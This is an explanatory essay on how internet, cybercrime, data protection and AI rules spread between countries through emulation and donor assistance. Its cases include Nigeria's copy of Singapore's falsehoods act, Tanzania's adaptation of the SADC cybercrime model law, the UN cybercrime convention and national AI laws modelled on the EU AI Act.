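# How AI safety and content rules spread between countries by emulation and assistance

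## How a rule moves from one country to another

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice changes the likelihood that another government makes the same choice. Political scientists have traced it in pensions, taxation, human rights treaties and smoking bans. Governments also borrow rules for the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the borrowers are low- and middle-income countries. Much of this borrowing happens through emulation, in which officials copy a policy because a respected or similar country has it, without first judging whether it works. Much of the rest involves assistance, in which a donor, international body or supplier makes a particular rule cheaper to adopt, for instance by paying for drafters, training officials or financing equipment.

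In November 2019 the Nigerian senator Mohammed Sani Musa introduced a Protection from Internet Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill that closely copied Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, passed that May. The Nigerian news site TheCable compared the two texts in *From title to content, Nigeria's 'social media bill' is a 'replica'*. Singapore's act forbids anyone, inside or outside the country, to communicate there a statement that they know or have reason to believe is false, if it is likely to harm security, public health or relations with other countries, or to sway an election. Musa's bill contained the same prohibition, with the same grounds in the same order, but used "transmit" instead of "communicate". It cut the maximum prison term from five years to three. The bill was 35 pages long, compared with 67 for the act, and the technology news site Techpoint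 Africa pointed out that the bill left vague some terms that the act defines.

Musa did not deny that the bill resembled Singapore's law. He answered that statutes are public documents and that countries facing similar problems inevitably draw lessons from one another. In an interview for *‘An attempt to gag the media’*, by the Committee to Protect Journalists, he said that British, EU and Emirati rules had guided him as well as Singapore's. Journalists and civil society groups opposed the bill. *Nigeria Needs a Network That Works for Everyone*, published by the Internet Society in February 2022, still described it as proposed legislation.

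### Four mechanisms

Musa's defence is, in effect, that he had learned from Singapore. Whether a government has learned or merely copied is an old question, and the terms for discussing it come partly from the sociology of organisations. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations grow more alike even as the people running them try to change them. They identified three pressures, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson review in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (2017). Coercive pressure comes from a state or another powerful body that can impose sanctions or withhold money. Normative pressure comes largely from professions, whose members learn a shared idea of good practice in training and bring it to their workplaces. Mimetic pressure arises when managers, often including those in technology ministries, cannot tell what works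 and so imitate a peer who seems successful.

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) took as their null hypothesis that each government acts independently, in response to its own circumstances. The alternatives they considered were learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

Officials learn when evidence from abroad changes their beliefs about what a policy does. In economists' version, officials assign probabilities to rival hypotheses and revise them with each foreign result, usually becoming more certain. A communications ministry would be learning if it legislated to make internet providers block phishing sites because it saw fraud losses fall after a neighbour did the same. It might still learn the wrong lesson, since officials notice conspicuous successes more readily than a full sample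 of cases. If rules spread through learning, adoptions should follow success. Learning therefore does not explain Musa's bill well, because he introduced it five months after Singapore's president had signed the original, when there was little experience to learn from.

Competition leads a government to change its rules when a rival's rules are drawing away investors or customers, whether or not its officials admire the policy. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weak protection, so a country that hosts call centres for European firms stands to lose contracts once a competing country passes a law that satisfies the EU. The symposium found a similar pattern in investment treaties. Developing countries were much more likely to sign them when their main economic competitors had signed, while a shared region, language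 or colonial history made no detectable difference.

In coercion, a stronger party changes a weaker one's incentives to get the policy it wants. Australia's 2004 trade agreement with the United States, for example, obliged it to limit internet providers' liability for their users' copyright infringements on terms close to American law. Simmons and colleagues say that to show coercion, a researcher must identify the coercer, show that it favoured the policy, and trace the channel of pressure to a country that depended on it. Even then, it may be unclear whether a government was coerced, because some welcome a lender's conditions as cover for changes they already wanted.

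Emulation, the remaining mechanism, is the closest fit for the Nigerian bill. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) calls it imitation and distinguishes it from learning. A learner focuses on an action and its consequences, like a child who sees someone burned by a hot stove and keeps away from it. An imitator focuses on the actor, like a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

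Shipan and Volden tested for four ways that policies spread (learning, imitation, competition and coercion) using data on three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. If cities learn, a city should be more likely to adopt a rule after many others in its state have, because it can draw on their experience. If cities imitate, adoption by the nearest larger city should matter. Competition should matter where a rule might send customers to nearby towns, and coercion where a state law limits what a city may do. Shipan and Volden found all four. The effect of imitation faded faster than the others, and small cities imitated more and learned less than large ones.

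It is uncertain how far the findings on city antismoking rules apply to national governments. Antismoking rules had a record of success, so the study could use the opportunity to learn as a proxy for learning itself. AI rules have no such record yet. But the finding about size seems likely to apply, since a small ministry, like a small city, has few people to evaluate a foreign rule before adopting it.

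### Why assistance cuts across them

Assistance can work through any of the four mechanisms, so it is not a fifth. Simmons and colleagues give the example of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). When the IMF attaches a policy to a loan, this looks like coercion. But the IMF also employs economists who publish and teach, and a finance ministry may follow their ideas because those ideas carry prestige. A donor-funded drafting mission is just as ambiguous, because the visiting lawyers may bring evidence of what has worked elsewhere, or only a respected model law and the assurance that modern states have such a law.

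It can also be hard to tell which way the influence runs. Many Latin American economists trained at the University of Chicago before their governments liberalised. Their training may have changed government policy, but Simmons and colleagues raise the possibility that leaders who already wanted liberal policies chose to send their officials there. Similarly, the ministries that send staff to a cybercrime workshop may be the ones already planning a law.

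Assistance reliably makes one option easier to adopt than others. A ministry with two lawyers can spend a year writing a cybercrime statute, or it can take a model text for national rules, along with people to explain it. A vendor package makes adoption easier still by combining equipment with financing, installation, staff training and operating practice, as in some of the network and surveillance projects of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Evidence of assistance therefore shows how a rule arrived, but not why the government wanted it.

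### The Brussels effect and the three models on offer

Rules can also cross borders without help or pressure. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this process the Brussels Effect. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU sets standards for much of the world simply by regulating its own market. In its account of *The Brussels Effect*, Columbia Law School contrasts this with rules that governments negotiate and rules that one state forces on others through sanctions.

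The Brussels effect takes two forms. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) illustrates both with the GDPR. In the de facto form, firms apply the EU rule worldwide, as Apple and Google did with GDPR standards. In the de jure form, foreign legislators write the rule into their own law. The GDPR inspired both California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law, which passed the same year and took effect in 2020. Only the de jure form is policy diffusion in the strict sense, because the de facto form needs no decision by a second government. The de facto form can still lead to the de jure form, since a company that already meets the EU standard loses little, and may gain, if its domestic rivals must meet it too.

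Bradford sets five conditions for the de facto form. The regulating jurisdiction needs a market too large for firms to give up, agencies able to enforce its rules, and the political will to make those rules strict, because a firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones. The target must be inelastic, meaning that it cannot escape the rules by moving. Consumers are inelastic because a company that wants European customers has to serve them under European rules, whereas capital can go elsewhere. Compliance must also be non-divisible, meaning that running a separate version for Europe is impossible or costs too much, so the firm applies the European rule everywhere.

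Crum doubts that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will repeat the GDPR's success. Privacy law had decades of precedent, while the risks of AI are far less settled. The AI market may not concentrate around a few large companies, and much of the act sets out procedures whose content is still undecided. He expects something closer to "experimentalist governance", in which regulators keep their autonomy, watch one another's results and copy selectively, which is mostly learning in the terms used above. He made this forecast before much of the act applied. Non-divisibility is also in doubt, because AI developers can keep a product out of Europe and offer it elsewhere, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama model that process images.

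Governments looking for an AI rule to copy can look to three main models. The EU's act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, puts heavy duties on others, such as screening job applicants, and adds separate duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. A law that follows this pattern is a risk-tier law. The United States has no general federal AI statute and relies on existing law, voluntary commitments by companies and a growing number of state laws. China issues binding rules for particular services, including recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, and requires many providers to register with the state and control what their systems produce. In a 2023 book that Crum discusses, Bradford calls the EU model rights-based, the US model market-driven and the Chinese model state-centred. She expects the three to continue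 to coexist, with the Chinese model gaining ground mainly outside the democracies.

### Telling diffusion from coincidence

Two governments may have similar laws without having looked at each other's. Gilardi (2016), a political scientist, distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, the degree to which policies grow alike, which is one possible outcome of that process. Countries facing the same problem may write the same rule. They may also have copied a common source, such as a model law, and there are only so many ways to define a computer or an algorithm in legal language. Timing can also mislead. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments everywhere faced the same new problem within months, so a burst of AI bills soon afterwards would be likely even if no drafter had read a foreign text.

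Researchers combine several kinds of evidence to trace how a rule moved. Shared wording is the strongest sign of copying when it is arbitrary, for example when two laws list the same items in the same odd order, or when a borrowed clause refers to an institution the borrower lacks. Timing can rule out a direction, since a country cannot copy a text that does not yet exist. Drafters' statements help, though a politician may name a flattering source instead of the real one. Records of assistance, such as contracts, mission reports and lists of workshop participants, show that contact took place. Comparisons with countries that did not adopt the rule are the hardest evidence to obtain and the kind that case studies most often lack. If countries that received drafting help passed the law no more often than similar countries that received none, the help probably made little difference.

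Nigeria's bill on online falsehood was almost certainly modelled on Singapore's earlier act. Its wording matches the act's, down to the order of the grounds, and its sponsor, Musa, named the act as a source. Emulation is likely, since neither TheCable nor CPJ reports any assistance from Singapore. It is unclear how much Singapore's example raised the odds of a Nigerian bill, because Musa might have found another text to adapt.

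AI registers, the public lists on which governments disclose the AI systems they use, illustrate why similar designs are not enough to show how a rule spread. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and reduced the registers' designs to 23 comparable fields. They measured the similarity of each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields that both had by the number that at least one had. They compared registers launched within two years of each other with those launched further apart and found no significant convergence over time. They also found no clear regional clusters, though the registers shared a core of descriptive fields. Das and Guha do not treat that core as proof of copying, because identifying a mechanism takes evidence of a relationship, such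 as a borrowed template, technical assistance or an account of the designers' decisions. The lack of convergence does not prove that each government worked alone either, since the idea of having a register may have spread even if its design did not.

### Text, institution, enforcement

A country can also copy a rule without fully carrying it out. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the formal structures society expects but carry on their daily work much as before, a practice known as decoupling. States do something similar. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang on international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed ones. Simmons and colleagues argue that this need not be bad faith, since a government may sincerely accept a norm it cannot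 afford to carry out.

Adoption has three depths. A rule reaches the depth of text when a government enacts or officially publishes it. It reaches the depth of institution when a named body has the legal power, staff and budget to apply it; a statute that only promises a regulator does not reach this depth. It reaches the depth of enforcement when inspections, orders, fines or court rulings take place under it. The enforcement gap is the distance between the text and evidence that anyone applies it. Binding law, which a regulator or court can enforce, may reach all three depths. Soft law, such as a strategy or a set of guidelines, can have an office responsible for it but reaches the depth of enforcement only if a binding law or a contract takes up its terms. Musa's bill drew attention but had not become law by the time of the 2022 account, so it had not reached even the first depth.

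The deepest level is difficult to measure, partly because organisations that decouple their formal rules from their practices have an interest in avoiding inspection, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson note. An empty enforcement record may therefore mean that a regulator does nothing or that it publishes nothing. In one study Boxenbaum and Jonsson review, American employers responded to equal-employment law by changing their formal structures first and their practices later, so a gap between the two one year after enactment is weaker evidence of lasting decoupling than a gap after ten years.

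How a country comes to adopt a rule may affect how fully it puts the rule into practice. A government that copies a law for prestige gets most of what it wants when the law passes, so it may have little reason to enforce it. Assistance can pay to train a regulator's staff or equip its laboratory. But enforcement needs funding every year and provokes opposition from the firms and agencies it affects. A donor can provide the funding for a while, but the government still has to deal with the opposition.

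## Model laws for cybercrime and data protection

Between 2001 and 2015, the same list of computer crimes spread from a European treaty to a Commonwealth model law, then to regional model laws for the Caribbean and southern Africa, and then to national statutes. Consultants hired by international organisations were responsible for much of its spread. Data protection law spread over the same years, but with a different incentive, the prospect of easier access to Europeans' personal data.

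### From a treaty to a model law

The Council of Europe, a human rights and legal organisation separate from the EU, adopted the *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually known as the Budapest Convention, in 2001. The treaty obliges its parties to criminalise acts such as breaking into computer systems, intercepting private transmissions, damaging data and computer fraud. Parties must also give their police powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. Article 15 requires safeguards on those powers, including, as appropriate, supervision by a judge or another independent body. The treaty's only publishing offences concern child pornography and copyright infringement. A separate protocol of 2003 covers racist and xenophobic material.

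A parliament cannot simply enact such a treaty, because the articles specify what national laws must achieve but leave the wording to each government. Even a small law ministry still has to draft the statute. The Commonwealth, an association mostly of Britain and its former colonies, set out to draft a model law that all its members could use.

The Commonwealth's experts first met in July 2000, while the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty was still a draft, and again in March 2002, after the treaty was finished. Canada had offered to pay for the second meeting, which seven people attended: two Canadians, one participant each from Dominica, Malaysia, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and a member of the Commonwealth's staff. Their text, the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Model Law on Computer and Computer Related Crime* (2002), is a complete bill with square brackets where each country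 fills in its name, prison terms and fines.

The Commonwealth experts recorded where they had departed from the treaty and why. The treaty's negotiators had cut the words "or any other function" from the definition of a computer system, apparently because the phrase would cover washing machines and cars that contain chips. The experts kept the phrase so that the definition could cover new technology, and relied on prosecutors not to bring absurd cases. They also left out forgery, fraud and intellectual property offences. Otherwise, according to a later Commonwealth Secretariat report, the model was almost wholly compatible with the Convention, as the model's drafters had intended.

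### The regional texts

The next versions came from joint projects of the European Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. HIPCAR, the Caribbean project, produced model texts for governments there. HIPSSA, which covered sub-Saharan Africa, helped the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, write a model law on computer crime and cybercrime. A third project covered the Pacific islands. The Commonwealth Secretariat recorded that by 2013 two other African blocs had their own drafts, a model bill for eastern and southern Africa and a directive for West Africa.

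HIPSSA then took the SADC text into individual ministries. ITU's project page *United Republic of Tanzania* lists two missions to Dar es Salaam. The first, on 4 and 5 February 2013, presented SADC's model laws on cybercrime, data protection and electronic transactions. The programme for the second, from 4 to 8 March, included an overview of a draft Tanzanian cybercrime bill. The agenda, *2nd Workshop on Transposition of SADC Cybersecurity Model Laws into National Laws* (2013), from Tanzania's Ministry of Communication, Science and Technology, provided for three draft bills that week. Its title uses "transposition", the EU legal term for writing a directive into national law, although the SADC model was not binding.

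The same specialists worked in several countries. Judith Tembo, a HIPSSA legal expert, presented *Workshop on Lesotho National Transposition of SADC Model Laws* (2013) at a workshop in Lesotho on 1 March 2013 and *Overview of Draft Zimbabwe Computer Crime and Cybercrime Bill* (2013) in Harare that July. Between those dates, the ITU consultant Marco Gercke explained the model law's principles in Namibia in *Cybercrime and the SADC Model Law* (2013). ITU's slides for Rwanda, *Transposition of SADC Cybersecurity Model Laws into National Laws* (2013), list the Caribbean project HIPCAR beside the SADC and other African texts as sources of good practice for a bill on electronic transactions.

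The Tanzanian case resembles the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell traced to professions. It also involved direct assistance, since a draft bill appeared within a month of the first presentation. Tanzania's government may still have wanted a cybercrime law before anyone offered to write one. Organizations have continued to publish templates, most recently the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Guidelines for a model law on computer-enabled and computer-related crimes* (2023).

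### How many countries used them

In February 2013 the Council of Europe surveyed the cybercrime laws of 33 Commonwealth countries. According to Digital Watch's *The cybercrime legislation of commonwealth states* (2013), the survey was meant to help a Commonwealth working group identify good practice and the need for reform. The Commonwealth Secretariat passed the results to law ministers. Twenty-three countries had used the Budapest Convention, the Commonwealth model law or both in drafting their laws, or had expressed an interest in joining the Convention. Five were known to have used neither text: the Bahamas, Bangladesh, Brunei, Fiji and Singapore. Another five, all in the Pacific (Nauru, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu), had no cybercrime law and planned to base one on Tonga's, which drew on both texts.

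The figure of 23 does not separate the treaty from the model law, and it includes countries that had only shown interest in joining, so the summary cannot support a count for either text alone. The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth model law promises co-ordinated cybercrime response* (2016) gave a figure of 22 countries that had based their laws on the model law, and credited it to the Council of Europe. It is unclear whether that figure came from a new count or a looser reading of the old one.

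Fifteen countries had laws largely consistent with the Convention, including Brunei and Singapore, which were both listed as having used neither text. Singapore passed its Computer Misuse Act in 1993, eight years before the Convention. A close match is therefore weak evidence of copying in this field, because many countries already punished the same few acts.

The Council of Europe's own estimate was much larger. It believed that at least 140 states had reformed or were reforming their cybercrime laws, and that some 90 per cent of them had used the Convention as a guideline or source. The Council had reason to estimate generously because it was assessing its own influence. It also sat on the working group that recommended its treaty to Commonwealth members, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Report of the Commonwealth Working Group of Experts on Cybercrime* (2014). The group chose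 the Convention because it was comprehensive, binding and in use, and because parties got support in applying it.

Countries took much longer to join the Convention on Cybercrime than to copy legal texts. Ifeanyi-Ajufo (2024), in *Commonwealth Countries' Cybercrime Laws*, found that only 18 per cent of the 56 Commonwealth countries were party to the Convention in mid-2023. Cameroon and Kiribati, two of the 23, have since joined, as have Papua New Guinea and Vanuatu, which had planned to copy Tonga. Fiji, which had used neither text, joined in 2024. The number of parties worldwide rose from 39 in June 2013 to 82 in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

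### One offence in three texts

Tanzania's *Cybercrimes Act, 2015* came into force in September 2015. It follows the order of the SADC model and includes two offences, "illegal remaining" in a computer system and "data espionage", that neither the Budapest Convention nor the Commonwealth model contains. Its definition of computer data ends with the phrase "including a program suitable to cause a computer system to perform a function", which appears word for word in both of those older texts.

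Article 6 of the Convention concerns hacking tools and stolen passwords. It is hard to draft because security staff use the same programs as intruders. For example, a tool that searches a network for weak points can help its owner fix them or an intruder exploit them.

| | Council of Europe convention, article 6 | Commonwealth Secretariat model law, section 9 | Tanzania, section 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
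| Which devices | Those designed or adapted "primarily" for one of four computer offences | Those designed or adapted for one of four computer offences | Those designed or adapted for "an offence" |
| Mental element | Intentional, and meant for use in one of the four offences | Intentional or reckless, and meant for use in one of the four offences | No intent stated for devices; intent required for passwords |
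| Exemption for testing and protecting systems | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty | Left to each country | A maximum, which each country fills in | A minimum: three years in prison, or a fine of 10 million shillings or three times the gain, or both |

The Commonwealth experts dropped the exemption in 2002 after a long discussion. They agreed that the offence should not catch people with innocent purposes, but thought its wording already protected them by requiring that a person act "without lawful excuse or justification" and intend the device for use in a crime. Tanzania's act keeps the idea of the first requirement in the word "unlawfully". But it does not require criminal intent for devices, so it lacks one of the two protections that had justified dropping the exemption.

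Tanzania may have dropped the intent requirement for devices by mistake. The Commonwealth model law puts the words about intent on a separate line after both devices and passwords, so they apply to both, but Tanzania's act puts them at the end of the paragraph on passwords, so they apply only to passwords. As a result, a network engineer who possesses an attack program for testing has to argue that the possession is not unlawful, and faces at least three years in prison or a heavy fine if the court disagrees.

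The changes to police powers look more deliberate. Under the Commonwealth model, a magistrate issues search warrants and a magistrate or judge must approve the interception of private messages, though police officers can order some things alone, such as the preservation of data for seven days. Under Tanzania's act, the officer in charge of a police station can order both searches and interception, although searches must also follow the country's other search laws. The police need to go to court when they meet resistance or would have to use force, or when they want to plant monitoring software on a suspect's computer. The court then hears them in private, without the other side.

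Tanzania also added a speech offence. Section 16 punishes anyone who publishes information on a computer system knowing that it is false, deceptive, misleading or inaccurate, with intent to defame, insult or mislead the public, among other aims. The minimum penalty is a fine of five million shillings or three years in prison. The Convention and the Commonwealth model contain no such offence. Neither does the SADC model, which goes straight from identity-related crimes to racist material, and Tanzania's act inserts section 16 between them. The foreign text did supply a bill of some fifty sections, most of them unremarkable, in which the speech offence could pass as one more kind of cybercrime.

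Courts have applied section 16. TanzLII, the online legal database that publishes the act, lists 19 judgments that cite it. In one, the court dismissed a constitutional challenge to section 16, reasoning that judges should assess the text and not speculate about abuse. In another, the court held that a message to a single person was not "publication" and that the prosecution had proved neither falsity nor intent. These cases show that the act is enforced, but not how often police use section 16 without going to trial. *Cybersecurity and Cybercrime*, by the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA), a press freedom group, examines how such laws have affected privacy and expression in six SADC countries besides Tanzania.

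Across Africa, 34 of 54 states had the main cybercrime offences largely in place by the end of 2023, according to the Council of Europe. Procedural law has lagged behind. Only 54 per cent of the world's states had specific powers for electronic evidence broadly in place by the end of 2025, according to *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Many of the others still use general search powers written for physical objects.

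### Data protection and the reward for copying

Data protection laws tell organisations how they may collect, use and share information about people. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, counted 76 countries with such laws in 2011, 132 in 2019 and 172 by March 2025. In *172 countries with data privacy laws*, Greenleaf (2025) calculates an average of 3.3 new countries a year since 1973 and 5.4 a year since 2020.

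In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) counts 12 countries that adopted their first data privacy law in 2023 and 2024. That pace is faster than the long-run average but probably not a peak. The number of countries with such laws had earlier risen from 76 to 132 in eight years, or seven a year, although some of that rise may reflect older laws that Greenleaf found later. Few countries now remain without a law, and Greenleaf concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws matter more than new ones.

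The EU gives other governments a reason to make their data protection laws resemble its own. Under the GDPR, personal data may flow freely to a country once the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. The EU's highest court has interpreted this to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The Commission examines the country's privacy law, its rules on access by police and intelligence services, its international commitments, and whether it has an effective independent regulator. It must review each decision at least every four years.

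Without an adequacy decision, every European company that sends data abroad needs another legal basis, usually a standard contract approved by the Commission. The company also has to check whether the destination's laws would undermine the contract. For example, each bank in Madrid that wants to use a call centre in Nairobi has to pay for its own check. An adequacy decision replaces thousands of these checks with one. Countries that adopt risk-tier AI laws get no comparable benefit, because the EU's AI Act has no adequacy procedure.

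Very few developing countries have received an adequacy decision. Argentina received one in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012, but no African country had one by the end of 2025. The Commission published a draft decision in Brazil's favour in September 2025, seven years after Brazil passed its law. The prospect of adequacy may have been enough for most adopters, or they may have had other reasons, such as domestic privacy scandals, regional treaties, the model laws that HIPSSA promoted alongside its cybercrime text, or the Council of Europe's data protection convention. Greenleaf's totals show when countries legislated, but not why. A stronger test would be whether countries legislate sooner when their rivals for European contracts have already done so, as Simmons and colleagues found for investment treaties.

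Kenya and Brazil followed the structure of the GDPR in their data protection laws but set much lower maximum fines. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 caps fines at 5 million shillings (roughly $39,000) or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower, so a multinational risks no more than the fixed sum for an infringement. Brazil's law allows fines of up to 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil, with a cap of 50 million reais.

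Regulators have also taken years to use their powers. South Africa passed its law in 2013 but brought most of it into force only in 2020. Its Information Regulator announced its first fine, 5 million rand against the country's justice department, in July 2023. In the same month Brazil's data protection authority imposed its first fine, 14,400 reais (about $3,000), on a small telephone marketing company. Kenya's regulator fined a digital lender, a restaurant and a school that September, four years after the act was passed. Nigeria imposed a much larger penalty in July 2024, when its competition and consumer agency ordered Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, to pay $220 million over its handling of Nigerians' data. A tribunal upheld the penalty in 2025. However, that agency was not the data protection regulator, and it relied partly on consumer law.

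These four countries have some of the better-resourced regulators in the developing world, so a typical developing country probably has a thinner record. Their delays of four to ten years fit the pattern Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe, in which formal structures change before practice does.

### Does transplanted law work?

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2003) compared how well legal institutions work in 49 countries, using measures such as the effectiveness of the courts, corruption and the risk that the government will seize property. Whether a country's law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian family mattered less than how the country had received it. Countries that took foreign law without adapting it, and whose people were not already familiar with its basic principles, did worse than the others. They called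 this the transplant effect, and reasoned that people use law they understand, which creates demand for good courts and lawyers.

The study covered whole legal systems, most of them received in the nineteenth century or earlier, so it applies to a single cybercrime or privacy statute only by analogy. The record of data protection laws fits its findings fairly well. Countries with little history of privacy regulation adopted these laws largely for the sake of foreign trade, and enforcement was slow. The Kenyan cases suggest how familiarity might grow, because people can understand the grievances without knowing the GDPR. The restaurant had posted a customer's photograph without consent, the school had published pictures of pupils without their parents' permission, and the lender had sent threatening messages to people whose contact details it had obtained from others.

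Tanzania's cybercrime act fits the theory less well. Parliament adapted the foreign text and the courts apply it, roughly as the theory predicts. But much of the adaptation consisted of removing safeguards and adding a speech offence, so an adapted law can work well for the government that adapted it without serving the people who live under it.

The difference between cybercrime and data protection laws may be due more to institutions than to familiarity. A cybercrime act gives new powers to existing police and prosecutors, who usually want them. A data protection act requires a new body, which may first have to restrain other parts of the government, as South Africa's regulator did when it fined the justice department.

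### The UN convention

The UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime treaty in December 2024, after Russia had promoted the idea. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *UN Cybercrime Convention, Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025) compares it with the Budapest Convention article by article. The UN treaty's definition of "electronic data" is the Budapest definition of "computer data" with the terms changed. Russia, which had long refused to join the Budapest Convention, helped spread its wording to states that had also stayed out.

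Unlike the old treaty, the new one covers the grooming of children online and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It also requires states to share electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison, even if no computer was used to commit it. Rights groups feared that governments would use this requirement to pursue critics abroad. To address this concern, the treaty forbids any interpretation that would permit suppressing human rights, including freedom of expression, and lets states refuse some requests.

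The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and 72 states signed it there, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. India, Indonesia and Botswana signed in the week to 25 September 2026. By then the convention had 95 signatories, including the EU, as successive updates to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* show. The United States did not sign at Hanoi, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, and was not among the later signatories.

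Ratification, which binds a state to the treaty, has been much slower. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. After the signing in Hanoi, the Global Initiative expected that this "should not take long", but by late September 2026 only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified, so the convention will not be in force before 2027. The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces the conditions that all three attached. Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images as contrary to Islamic law and its own legislation. Azerbaijan will treat minor cases of the hacking-tools offence as less than a crime. Vietnam, which passed a far stricter cybersecurity law in 2018, declared that the treaty has no direct effect in its courts.

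Much of the treaty's appeal to developing countries comes from its chapter on technical assistance. Under it, parties are to consider giving one another training, expertise and technology on mutually agreed terms, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries, and to try to contribute regularly to a voluntary UN fund. The chapter does not oblige rich states to pay a particular sum. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime in Vienna serves as the secretariat, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*, so a ministry that wants help with a cybercrime bill will be able to choose between that office and the Council of Europe's programme office. During the Biden administration, an American official told a UN committee that states should pair the treaty's police powers with strong domestic safeguards, oversight and investment in capacity, according to TechCentral.ie.

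Tanzania signed the convention on the first day. Article 11 of the convention, on hacking tools, exempts authorised testing in nearly the same words as the 2001 Budapest Convention. Tanzania's act has no such exemption, and ratifying would not compel the country to add one, because in both treaties the exemption only limits what a state must punish. Governments remain free to punish more, which helps to explain how the exemption could be lost between the Budapest Convention and Tanzania's act without anyone breaking a rule.

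## National AI laws drafted on the EU pattern

Developing countries that have drafted binding AI laws have mostly started from the EU's AI Act, much as earlier drafters started from the Convention on Cybercrime. The act is far longer than the convention, with 113 articles and thirteen annexes, and much of it relies on bodies that a borrowing country may not have. Vietnam, Peru and Kazakhstan have enacted laws that follow its pattern at least in part. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Kenya and Ethiopia had bills in 2026, and Nigeria was considering one.

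### What there is to copy

The definitions are the easiest part of the EU AI Act to copy, because a parliament can adopt them without creating any new body. A provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. When a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

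Enforcing the bans also requires an authority that is willing to confront powerful users, because one ban restricts live facial recognition by the police. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. The newest ban, on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

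The act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which it defines in two annexes. One lists sensitive uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. The other covers AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Any country can copy the list of uses, but the product rules depend on existing safety laws and inspectors for those products.

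Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Before sale, they must also show that the system meets these requirements. Providers can do this themselves for most of the listed uses, but many product makers need an outside assessor approved by the state, known as a notified body. The EU leaves details such as the acceptable error rate to technical standards, which two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a company following a published standard complies. Without standards, each company and inspector has to interpret the act's general terms alone.

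Fines for the worst breaches of the EU AI Act can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The same fines would deter companies less in a small country, because many could afford to leave its market.

The Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models that was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. All developers of such models must document them, summarise their training data and have a policy on copyright. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of those models must also test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office enforces the chapter, and a Code of Practice shows companies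 how to comply. To enforce a similar chapter, another country would need engineers who can examine the most advanced models and enough leverage to make their developers cooperate, a combination few governments have.

### Vietnam's law and its sources

Vietnam wrote its AI law quickly. In June 2025 the National Assembly passed a Law on Digital Technology Industry that included rules on AI. In late August the government told the Ministry of Science and Technology to draft a separate AI law, and the ministry published a draft about a month later, according to *Vietnam's draft AI law* (2025), an analysis by Baker McKenzie's Vietnamese affiliate. The Assembly passed the final version on 10 December, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour. It took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced the earlier AI rules, which had applied for two months.

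According to the state news agency's report of the vote, *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VNA, 2025), the safeguards for high-risk systems in Vietnam's law draw on the EU and South Korea, while the measures to promote the industry resemble Japan's. Those measures include a national AI fund, vouchers for startups, and supervised trials that can earn a company full or partial exemption from its duties under the law.

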